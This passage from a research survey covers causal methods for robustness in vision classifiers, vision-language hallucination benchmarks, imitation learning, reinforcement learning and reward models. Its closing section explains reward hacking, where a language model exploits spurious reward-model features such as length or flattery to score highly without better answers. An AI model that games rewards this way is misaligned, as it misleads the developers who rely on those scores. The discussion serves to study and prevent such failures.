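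*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) removes the filters (learned pattern detectors) in a network's last convolutional layer one at a time. If the predicted class has probability P with the filter and P′ without it, the filter's "counterfactual information" is P − P′. The method looks for attacked images by checking these values for unusual patterns. On 300 ImageNet images, the basic iterative method, an attack similar to PGD, left no filter with a positive value, so a simple rule caught every attacked image. This may be because the attack makes the network so confident that removing any single filter barely changes the probability.

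Another of Debbi's tests compares an image's values with those of a typical image of the predicted class. It accepted more of the images altered by untargeted PGD (183 of 300) than of the clean images (169 of 300). Of the 131 clean images that failed, the network had misclassified 64. The other 67 were classified correctly, so they were false alarms.

Both quantities describe the causes of the prediction Ŷ, not of the true label Y. Masking a shadow on an X-ray or removing a filter can change the predicted diagnosis, but not the patient's disease. If a network has learned to recognise cows by grass, its grass filter will have positive counterfactual information for "cow", although grass is a spurious feature. Debbi calls filters with positive values robust features, but the measurement can't establish that they are robust. Masked images also differ from ordinary photographs, so the network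 may be responding partly to their unfamiliarity.

### A causal graph of the camera

In dim light, a photographer can open the aperture, lengthen the exposure or raise the ISO. A wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, a longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and a higher ISO adds noise. Real photographs therefore often have several distortions at once, but the usual robustness tests apply blur, noise or low contrast separately. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, instead measure how a model's accuracy depends on the conditions that cause the distortions. They build on *RobustCLEVR* (2023), which used causal graphs to generate combinations of distortions.

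The auditor lists the recorded imaging factors and draws the arrows between them from knowledge of the camera and its surroundings. The graph is thus an assumption and not something the method learns from data. All the factors can affect the image, and a score M records whether the model's prediction matches the label. The average causal effect of changing a factor V from v to ṽ is

ACE(V: v → ṽ) = E[M | do(V = ṽ)] − E[M | do(V = v)].

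If M is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, this is the change in accuracy that would result if every picture had been taken with V = ṽ instead of V = v. The auditor doesn't have to retake the pictures, because the graph shows which other factors W to adjust for. With a regression model μ̂(w, v) that predicts M from the recorded settings, the estimate is the backdoor formula averaged over the n pictures:

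(1/n) Σ_w [ μ̂(w, ṽ) − μ̂(w, v) ]

Drenkow and colleagues fit μ̂ with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent interactions between factors. This regression is the only part they fit to data, so they don't need to know the equations that link the factors.

One of their graphs shows how an intervention carries through. Its factors are lighting L, exposure E, defocus D and noise N. Leaving out the functions that keep each value within the renderer's range, the equations are

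E := −0.223L + U_E

D := −0.800L + 0.800E + U_D

N := −0.322E − 0.909D + U_N

Intervening to raise exposure E by 1 raises defocus D by 0.8. It also lowers noise N by 0.322 directly and by 0.909 × 0.8 through D, or about 1.05 in total. The effect of exposure on accuracy therefore includes the effects of both changes. A test of one corruption at a time would change exposure but hold defocus and noise fixed.

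Lighting is a confounder. If L and U_E each have variance 1, pictures with one more unit of exposure have 0.97 units more defocus on average, but the causal effect is 0.80. Adjusting for L removes the difference. The auditor should not adjust for D or N, because they are effects of exposure and holding them fixed would remove part of the effect the audit is meant to measure. Drenkow and colleagues drew the weights at random, so these equations do not describe a real camera.

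### Combined and single corruptions

To check the estimates against true effects, Drenkow and colleagues generated ten random graphs, each linking five corruptions such as noise, blur and low contrast, with a 50 per cent chance of an arrow between any two. For each graph, they drew severities of 0, 1 or 2 and applied the corruptions to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They could then intervene on one severity, redraw the others and measure the true change in accuracy.

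The experiments used ResNet50, ConvNext-B and Swin-B, three classifiers trained on clean ImageNet images. The table gives the true change in ResNet50's accuracy, in percentage points, when a corruption's severity rises from 0 to 1.

| Corruption | Applied alone | Weakest effect in any graph | Strongest effect in any graph | Graphs that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −6.3 | −12.5 | 8 |
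| Defocus blur | −19.6 | −7.3 | −18.8 | 4 |
| Low contrast | −14.1 | −23.2 | −28.0 | 3 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −0.3 | −13.6 | 6 |
| Brightness | −4.7 | 0.0 | −4.8 | 4 |

Low contrast does more damage in every graph that includes it than impulse noise does in any graph, although tests of single corruptions would rank impulse noise as about twice as damaging. Part of the reason is probably that ResNet50 classifies 76.1 per cent of clean pictures correctly but only 28 to 49 per cent of the pictures in these collections, which leaves fewer correct predictions for impulse noise to spoil. Low contrast could do more damage because it raises the severity of other corruptions or because it makes pictures with the same amount of noise harder to classify. The average causal effect includes both without separating them.

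Each graph's arrows also determine the order in which the corruptions are applied, which affects the final image. For example, blurring removes some of the noise only if the noise was added first. Some of the variation between graphs may therefore come from the order of the edits rather than from how one corruption's severity affects another's.

The audits can also distinguish models with similar overall accuracy. In one collection, ConvNext-B classified 53.4 per cent of pictures correctly and Swin-B 55.8 per cent. Low contrast reduced ConvNext-B's accuracy by 22.5 points and Swin-B's by 17.1, whereas pixelation reduced ConvNext-B's by only 2.4 points and Swin-B's by 8.3. A developer choosing between them would want to know whether the cameras are likely to produce low-contrast or pixelated images.

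Estimates from the unmanipulated collections were close to the true effects. The average error ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 points across classifiers, although individual estimates were off by up to 2.9 points.

Results for other tasks are less clear. In the later conference version, Drenkow and colleagues used the exposure graph to test six models that divide computer-generated scenes into separate objects. GNM and SPAIR had almost the same average overlap with the correct outlines (57.8 and 57.5 per cent), but the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points for GNM and 3.1 for SPAIR. They claim in the main text that the audit also found different sensitivities in similarly accurate models that estimate motion between video frames. But the appendix of the 2024 version lists nearly identical effects for all three of these models, such as 57.7, 58.0 and 58.0 for the aperture setting.

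### When the camera graph is wrong

An auditor may leave out arrows or add false ones, so Drenkow and colleagues repeated the estimates with random mistakes in the graphs. Leaving out one arrow raised the average error by 0.04 to 0.07 points, and leaving out up to four raised it by 0.38 to 0.44. Adding up to four false arrows raised it by at most 0.04 points. They conclude that the method tolerates a small number of errors.

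False arrows should do little harm here. The graph may not contain loops, so a false arrow into a factor can only come from something that the factor doesn't affect, and adjusting for such a variable introduces no bias in these simulations. The small effect of missing arrows is more surprising. A random graph with five factors has five arrows on average, so leaving out four removes most of the adjustment. If the error then rises by less than half a point, confounding was probably weak in most of these collections. We can therefore learn little from this test about how much a wrong graph would matter when confounding is strong.

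It also omits the mistake that seems most likely with real photographs, which is leaving a common cause out of the graph. In the simulations, severities were independent of what the picture showed. In a real collection, night pictures may show different animals from daytime ones, and sports photographers use short exposures. If some subjects are harder to recognise than others, the subject confounds the relationship between camera settings and accuracy. An auditor could add the subject to the graph, but only if the relevant differences between subjects have been recorded.

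Drenkow and colleagues did not audit real photographs, because public image collections usually lack camera settings. They argue that experts know enough about cameras and optics to draw plausible causal graphs, and they call for datasets that keep the camera settings.

### Replacing an object

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. They sometimes report objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, attribute much of this to objects often appearing together in training pictures. A model trained on pictures where skis usually appear with people might report skis whenever a picture shows a person on snow, or miss the skis when a bear is standing on them.

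Their graph is

X ← C → Y,  X → Y ← Q,

where X is the image, Q the question, Y the model's answer and C the "co-occurrence bias", meaning the tendency of certain objects to appear together. They treat C as a confounder of image and answer. As with the Causal Information Bottleneck, the direct arrow into the answer cannot describe a trained model. This makes the test simpler than the graph suggests, because there is no confounding to adjust for. Showing the model two versions of an image and comparing its answers directly measures the effect of the change.

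To make the second version, Xu and colleagues choose an object to replace and another to keep as context. They list objects that rarely appear with the context object, and Gemini, Google's vision-language model, picks a replacement that would suit the picture. A segmentation model outlines the original object, and an image generator fills a slightly enlarged version of that area with the replacement. They discarded poor results by hand, leaving 1,387 edited images made from 757 photographs.

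They define two quantities, with x_cf as the edited image:

Average causal effect: ACE = E[Y | do(X = x_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

Direct causal strength: DCS = E[Y | do(X = x_cf), Q]

For the benchmark, Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so both quantities can be calculated from accuracies. The questions concern the context object (Q_c, correct answer "yes"), the replacement (Q_cf, "yes") and absent objects that often accompany the original object (Q_a, "no"). This gives three scores:

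Context change: CAC = Acc(X, Q_c) − Acc(X_cf, Q_c)

Absent-object change: AAC = Acc(X_cf, Q_a) − Acc(X, Q_a)

"Hallucination rate" for the replacement: CHR = 1 − Acc(X_cf, Q_cf)

CAC is the average causal effect with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the model recognises the context object less often when the object that usually appears with it is gone. A positive AAC means that the model reports fewer absent objects after the edit, as expected if the original object had been prompting those reports. CHR comes from the direct causal strength, which is accuracy on edited images alone.

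### Results for nine vision-language models

The table gives the three scores in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the share of context objects that each model missed in the original photographs.

| Model | CAC | AAC | CHR | Context objects missed in originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-onevision-7B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
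| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2_6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 | 11.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 18.1 |

Only AAC measures hallucination in the usual sense of reporting something absent. CAC and CHR concern objects in the picture that the model fails to report. AAC was large for Kimi-VL, whose false reports fell from 24.8 to 14.6 per cent after the edit, and for InternVL2.5. For six of the nine models it was 1.5 points or less.

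CHR is also a weak measure of the effect of co-occurrence. Six models missed the out-of-place replacement less often than ordinary context objects in untouched photographs. The comparison is rough, because the replacements may be larger or easier to see. But it suggests that Qwen2.5-VL's high CHR of 27.3 per cent reflects a general tendency to answer "no", since the model also missed 30.0 per cent of context objects in the originals. Xu and colleagues contrast this CHR with LLaVA-NEXT's 6.8 per cent to suggest that newer models can be more prone to spurious correlations. However, Qwen2.5-VL was less affected than LLaVA-NEXT on the two scores that involve a comparison.

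### Editing artefacts

The remaining evidence, CAC and AAC, was positive for all nine models, as Xu and colleagues' account predicts. However, both scores also rise when a model answers "yes" less often to edited images, whether the object in question is present or absent. If traces of editing make a model answer this way, it will appear to rely on co-occurrence even if it doesn't.

Editing could also damage the context object. The generator fills an area larger than the outline of the original object, so replacing a skier might erase part of the skis. A model that then fails to report the skis may be responding to the damaged skis rather than the skier's absence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural blending and damage to context objects could interfere with the results. To check the edits, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Within the edited area,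 the average match with the original object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the match with the replacement rose from 20.6 to 27.5. These scores are good evidence that the replacement is visible, but they don't cover the rest of the picture or the condition of the context object.

Discarding poor images by hand may not be enough either. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) compared captions for original images with captions for versions in which a generator had reconstructed damaged areas. Even when the reconstructions looked coherent, some captions misidentified objects or their attributes.

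The same problem affects Causal-HalBench's test with free descriptions. All seven models tested mentioned absent objects in a larger share of descriptions for the edited images than for the whole collection. For Qwen2.5-VL, the shares were 54.7 and 44.1 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correlations, but an image generator that painted ambiguous shapes, or extra objects missing from the annotations, would also raise the share for the edited images.

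Other researchers have developed checks for such artefacts. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the area that should change, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. This would catch damage to a distant context object, but not traces of editing within the area. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated its evaluation of 19 models with a second image generator of a different type. Its main findings held, so they are less likely to be artefacts of one generator.

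*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of editing directly by running 500 images through the same editor twice, once with an instruction to remove an object and once with an instruction to preserve the image. Qwen3.5-9B's answers shifted much more after a removal. On a scale from 0 (no change in the probabilities of the answers) to 1, the difference was 0.061, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.042 to 0.081. Artefacts from merely passing an image through the editor therefore cannot explain the whole effect. Editing artefacts might still explain more of it than this control suggests, because filling the gap left by an object probably leaves more traces than preserving the whole image.

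Xu and colleagues report no control of this kind. A suitable one for Causal-HalBench would replace the skier with a different skier, using the same outline and generator. Both edits would then leave similar traces, but only replacing the skier with a bear would break the usual association between people and skis. An easier check would use the existing images and ask about objects unrelated to the one replaced. If the model answers "yes" less often for those objects too, the edit has made it less likely to answer "yes" in general. Tests that rewrite text to change a single property need similar controls, because a rewrite can also change other properties.

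## Imitation learning: when a policy mistakes an effect of the expert's action for its cause

A policy is a model that chooses actions, and those actions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's answer to one picture does not change the next picture it receives. In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains it to predict the expert's action from the observation at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a policy more information can make it behave worse even when its predictions improve.

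De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained with both the road and the dashboard in view learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly, while a policy trained without the dashboard in view drives well. They call this error causal misidentification, though later papers mostly call it causal confusion. A model that learns human preferences can make a similar error about why people preferred one answer to another.

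### The graph over time

Let Hᵗ be the hazard on the road at time t, Aᵗ the driver's action and Lᵗ the light, which shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. In the recordings, the graph is

Hᵗ⁻¹ → Aᵗ⁻¹ → Lᵗ,  Hᵗ⁻¹ → Hᵗ → Aᵗ.

The light has no effect on the driver's action. The light and the braking correlate because the hazard that caused the earlier braking usually still exists. In de Haan and colleagues' general graph, the previous state and action together influence every part of the current observation Xᵗ, but only some of those parts influence the expert.

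Suppose the driver starts or stops braking in one time step out of 20. A policy that copies the light then matches the recordings 95 per cent of the time. A policy that responds to hazards but sometimes fails to detect them might match only 90 per cent of the time, so training favours the policy that copies the light.

On the road, the policy replaces the driver, which is an intervention on the equation for A. In the recordings, the light was evidence of a hazard because the driver had responded to one, but now it shows the policy's own previous action. A policy that copies the light therefore repeats its first action forever, so if the car sets off with the brake released, it never brakes. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a robust policy has to model P(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the expert's response if the observation were set by intervention.

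They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game as evidence that this happens even without a contrived light. The experiment compared two policies with the same architecture, only one of which received the car's past positions.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
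| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Ordinary overfitting would not explain this, because the policy with history also predicted held-out recordings better. But the experiment does not show which part of the history caused the harm.

### Why recordings are not enough to find the causes

A statistical test on the recordings might identify the expert's causes. In the graph, a variable that influences the expert should still carry information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added the previous action to the two true causes and measured the information in bits.

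| Variable | Information about the expert's action | Information left once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The test would reject all three because the simulator is deterministic. The previous state and action already determine the current state, so even a true cause adds no information. Finding the causes therefore requires an intervention.

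### One network for many graphs

If the observation has n variables, each may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs. De Haan and colleagues write each one as a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, and train a single network on all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The product X ⊙ G sets the excluded variables to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish an excluded variable from one whose true value is zero. Each training example comes with a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables.

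The second stage looks for the best mask. In "policy execution", the algorithm draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward R. It then fits

R ≈ w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ + b

by linear regression. The weight wᵢ estimates how much the reward changes when variable i is visible. The algorithm draws later masks with probability proportional to exp(w·G), so it includes helpful variables more often, and finally returns the most probable mask. It needs to estimate only n + 1 numbers, so it never has to list the 2ⁿ masks.

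The shortcut assumes that the value of one variable does not depend on which others are visible. Suppose a driving policy scores 0 with neither hazard nor light visible, 4 with only the light, 10 with only the hazard and 7 with both. Averaged over all four masks, showing the light adds half a point, so the regression would at first keep it. But the hazard has a much larger weight, so the algorithm draws more masks that include it, and the estimated value of the light turns negative. Drawing promising masks more often corrects the error here, but won't necessarily do so in every problem.

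The other search method runs a mixture of the policies, picks the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers.

### Results on MountainCar, Hopper and Atari

The experiments added the previous action to the observation, as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. In Pong, the policy given this digit predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings better than the policy given the original game screen, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never matched them.

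Hopper is a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the other three tasks are Atari games. The table compares the results of policy execution with those of a policy trained without the previous action.

| Task | Variables | Possible masks | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 | 8 | Close to the comparison policy after tens of episodes |
| Hopper | 14 | 16,384 | Close to the comparison policy after tens of episodes |
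| Pong | 30 | About 1 billion | Matched the comparison policy |
| Enduro | 30 | About 1 billion | Improved |
| UpNDown | 50 | About 1 quadrillion | Matched the comparison policy |

In MountainCar and Hopper, de Haan and colleagues confirmed that the search selected the true causes and excluded the previous action. This is stronger evidence for the causal explanation than the rewards alone, because choosing among policies by reward should improve the reward no matter why the policies differ.

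Masking single pixels would not work for the Atari games, so the method first compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers with a β-VAE, an autoencoder trained so that each number tends to represent a separate aspect of the image. This encoding alone lowered the scores somewhat, and the Atari comparison policies in the table also used it. In Pong, varying the numbers that the search had excluded changed the digit but not the ball or paddles.

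The method fails if a single variable mixes causes with other information, and a β-VAE may not prevent this. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to MountainCar's three variables, so that each new variable mixed all of them. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of policy execution, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

### Is it ordinary distribution shift?

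In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that causal confusion comes from limited data or a limited model, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs, and is not a causal problem. The supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed in these experiments, so behaviour cloning would learn the right policy given unlimited data that cover every situation.

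If a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected number of errors can grow with T²ε, because one error may lead to a state missing from the expert's recordings, where every later action could be wrong too. DAgger, a standard remedy, runs the policy, has the expert label each state it reaches with the right action, and trains the policy on those labels. The policy learns to recover from mistakes, and the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the expected number of errors. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1.

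The observation as a whole is not confounded with the expert's action if it contains everything the expert responds to. But the light alone is confounded with that action through the path Lᵗ ← Aᵗ⁻¹ ← Hᵗ⁻¹ → Hᵗ → Aᵗ. Given Hᵗ, the light adds no information about the action, so a policy trained on unlimited data would learn to ignore it. Real recordings, however, may contain almost no cases in which the light is on and the road is clear, and a pedestrian is harder to recognise than a light, so a policy trained on them may rely on the light instead.

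If the policy can't see the hazard at all, more data will not help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder that makes the driver brake and turns on the light. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

De Haan and colleagues' experiments support much of the objection. DAgger fixed the problem, but it needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. GAIL, which trains a policy through trial runs until its behaviour resembles the expert's, learned about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action as an input. But it needed about 1,500 episodes there, while the mask search needed tens, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games.

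The causal method's main advantage is therefore that it needs less interaction, though this advantage is limited. Mask search with expert queries outperformed DAgger for the same number of queries, but it closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper and was ineffective on Atari. Mask search with policy execution did better but requires rewards, which behaviour cloning does not use.

Later methods tried to avoid both requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading variable is the previous action, so it needs no search and can train from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose the masks by varying the starting state of episodes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences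 the expert, but they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

### Causal Inference Q-Networks: interference with observations

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of an expert's actions, but misleading inputs can still harm it. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, consider sensors that sometimes fail. At each step, the policy receives

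x′ₜ = iₜ I(xₜ) + (1 − iₜ) xₜ,

where xₜ is the true observation, I is a type of interference and iₜ is 1 with a fixed probability. The interference can be a blank screen, a frozen frame, random noise or an FGSM attack. In causal terms, a blank screen is a hard intervention on the observation, and added noise is a soft one.

The causal graph for the Causal Inference Q-Network has a hidden variable zₜ, which consists of the true state and the recent interference labels. Arrows run from zₜ to the received observations, the interference label iₜ and the Q-values. A Q-value is the expected total future reward from taking an action. The network estimates zₜ from the received observation and predicts whether interference has occurred. It then computes the Q-values with one of two networks, one for clean observations and the other for corrupted ones. It receives the true interference labels during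 training but uses its own predictions during testing.

The network outperformed all the alternatives, including one that also learned from the labels, in four simulated environments. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, Yang and colleagues measured how often the chosen action matched the one the same policy would have chosen with clean observations. When FGSM interfered with 20 per cent of observations, the actions matched 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent for an ordinary Q-network. The second figure is surprisingly low, given that four out of five observations were clean, and would make sense only if each decision depended on many recent frames.

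The protection was partly specific to the interference used in training. A network trained on random noise scored 195.1 on CartPole with random noise but 154.2 under FGSM. Training on both restored the score to 195.0. FGSM is a weak attack, and the results do not show how the network would perform against an attacker who targeted its interference detector.

Calling zₜ a confounder adds little here. A random draw independent of the state determines when interference occurs, so nothing confounds interference with reward. The useful causal assumption is just that a blank screen changes the policy's input but not the cart's position.

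### Training against a shifting confounder

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, study a confounder that does create a spurious correlation. Human activity, for instance, makes traffic heavy by day and light at night. A policy trained on such data may fail at night when a special event fills the roads. In their graph, a hidden variable cₜ influences several parts of the next state, along with the current state and action:

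(sₜ, aₜ, cₜ) → sₜ₊₁ⁱ for each part i of the state

They look for the policy with the best reward under the worst permitted distribution of the confounder:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒰} V(π, P)

Here V is the expected total reward and 𝒰 is a set of distributions of c close to the one in training. Earlier robust methods allowed small changes to the state or its transitions in any direction. Changing c instead alters brightness and traffic in the ways the graph allows, and these shifts can be large.

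Nobody observes c, so the practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates its effects. It picks one part of a recorded state, such as brightness, and replaces it with the value from another recorded state that differs greatly in brightness but little in everything else. A learned model with a sparse causal graph then predicts the next state and reward, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data. The swap is closer to a hard intervention on brightness than to a shift in human activity. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swapping values can also break true causal links.

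They built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation changes between training and testing. The scores below are relative to the training-environment score of SAC, the ordinary algorithm that RSC-SAC extends.

| Task | SAC, after the change | RSC-SAC, after the change | RSC-SAC, training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, with traffic linked to daylight | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
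| Opening a door, with handle position linked to door position | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score after the change in all eight tasks. Methods trained to withstand small perturbations sometimes did worse than SAC, which agrees with the finding that adversarial training does not remove image classifiers' reliance on spurious features. The tests somewhat favour RSC-SAC, because their designers chose correlations between separate state variables, the kind that swapping values breaks. All the states were short lists of numbers, and the algorithm would need a learned encoding to work with images.

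### Have larger datasets removed the problem?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they have not. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge in driving. Developers have since added vision-language models to driving systems, with better results in simulation, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that standard driving metrics cannot show whether the gains come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language. The evidence for robots is more direct.

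How much a policy copies past actions depends on its type. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared how well the previous action predicts the next one in learned policies and in the expert. Policies trained by regression were more predictable than the expert, as copying would imply. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, used past actions too little. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones improved their success rates. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that such training does not always help, and that part of the gain came from freezing the image encoder. *BPP* (2026) adds that long histories contain misleading patterns besides past actions.

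Large robot policies also take instructions in words, which creates a new opportunity for confusion. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without any instructions, and it still succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the version with instructions. The scene usually revealed the task. *APT* (2026) shows why training then gives little reason to listen. With a for the action, v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty,

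H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the most that instructions can reduce the training loss, and it is close to zero if the image almost determines the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy given the instruction "xxx" carried out nearly the same movement as before, and it reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there.

Some policies ignore language less completely. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two recent models reacted little when the instruction named an absent object but strongly when it was empty or changed a direction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the reverse shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement and overrides what the camera shows. Architecture matters as well as data, since *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that different architectures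 trained on the same data differed substantially in their reliance on shortcuts, and that the size of the underlying vision-language model did not predict this reliance.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined why scale has not helped more. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes, combines many smaller datasets, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. The source dataset is therefore a confounder:

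viewpoint ← source dataset → task

Three policies trained on the collection picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel, because the coke task belonged to the dataset that the scene resembled. For two sources with no viewpoints or tasks in common, and with the two varying independently within each source, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the association, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

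4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy of viewpoints and tasks within the sources, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per source, C = 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With two of each, equally common, C = 4 and the association falls to 0.5. More episodes of the same kind leave it unchanged.

They tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another, then swapped the viewpoints.

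| Fine-tuning data | Rate of following the viewpoint instead of the instruction | Success on the swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The third object worked because each viewpoint now came with two possible tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between them. Adding viewpoints is not enough by itself, since success on new combinations fell to zero when Xing and colleagues raised the number from 2 to 10 in simulation but gave each task its own viewpoints. Their remedies worked in small experiments, but the team has not tried them on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

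## Reward models for language models: separating quality from length and style

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers of language models usually learn one from human judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can rely on features that didn't cause people's choices, just as an imitation policy can rely on features that didn't cause a driver to brake. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the language model learns to write long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high predicted reward without behaving better.

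### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula turns two of these numbers into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),  σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73 per cent. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, training minimises the average of

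−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction, so rewards are not comparable across prompts.

Length can predict preferences in two ways:

length ← quality → preference

length → preference ← quality

Two causal graphs can explain why raters prefer longer answers. In the first, good answers are longer because they explain more, and raters respond only to the explanation. In the second, raters mistake length for thoroughness, so padding an answer makes them more likely to choose it. Length then causes the recorded preference, but not the quality developers want. A method that found every cause of the preference would exclude length in the first graph but keep it in the second. Formatting and flattery can be related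 to preference in either way.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2023) studied this failure in simulated control tasks. Some learned rewards predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly, but policies trained to maximise them behaved poorly. Features that correlated with the preferences without causing them made the problem worse, as did noisy preferences and missing information about the state. Maximising the learned reward took the policy into situations the preference data did not cover, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

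### RRM: pairing answers with other prompts

In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the properties of an answer into a contextual signal, which depends on both prompt and answer, and artefacts such as length, which depend on the answer alone. They intervene by matching answers with prompts other than their own. For a prompt asking why leaves turn yellow, they add pairs in which the preferred answer about leaves beats an answer to another question, and pairs in which two answers to another question tie. The mismatched answers are as long and polished as any others, so only relevance to the prompt can explain the labels.

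A reward model can fit these pairs and still have one kind of length bias. For example, a reward that is zero for irrelevant answers and grows with length for relevant ones fits every added pair, because it ranks the answer about leaves above the borrowed one and scores two borrowed answers equally. The added pairs show that length can't make up for irrelevance, but they don't compare a long and a short answer that are equally good and equally relevant.

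### Crome: rewriting answers along quality attributes

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add rewritten answers. In the graph for their method, Crome, the true reward depends only on the question Q and the answer's quality attributes C(A), such as factual accuracy:

R* = f(Q, C(A))

Length, format and other spurious attributes may correlate with these but do not enter the equation. The method has four steps:

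1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the quality attributes that matter for the task.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The method places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
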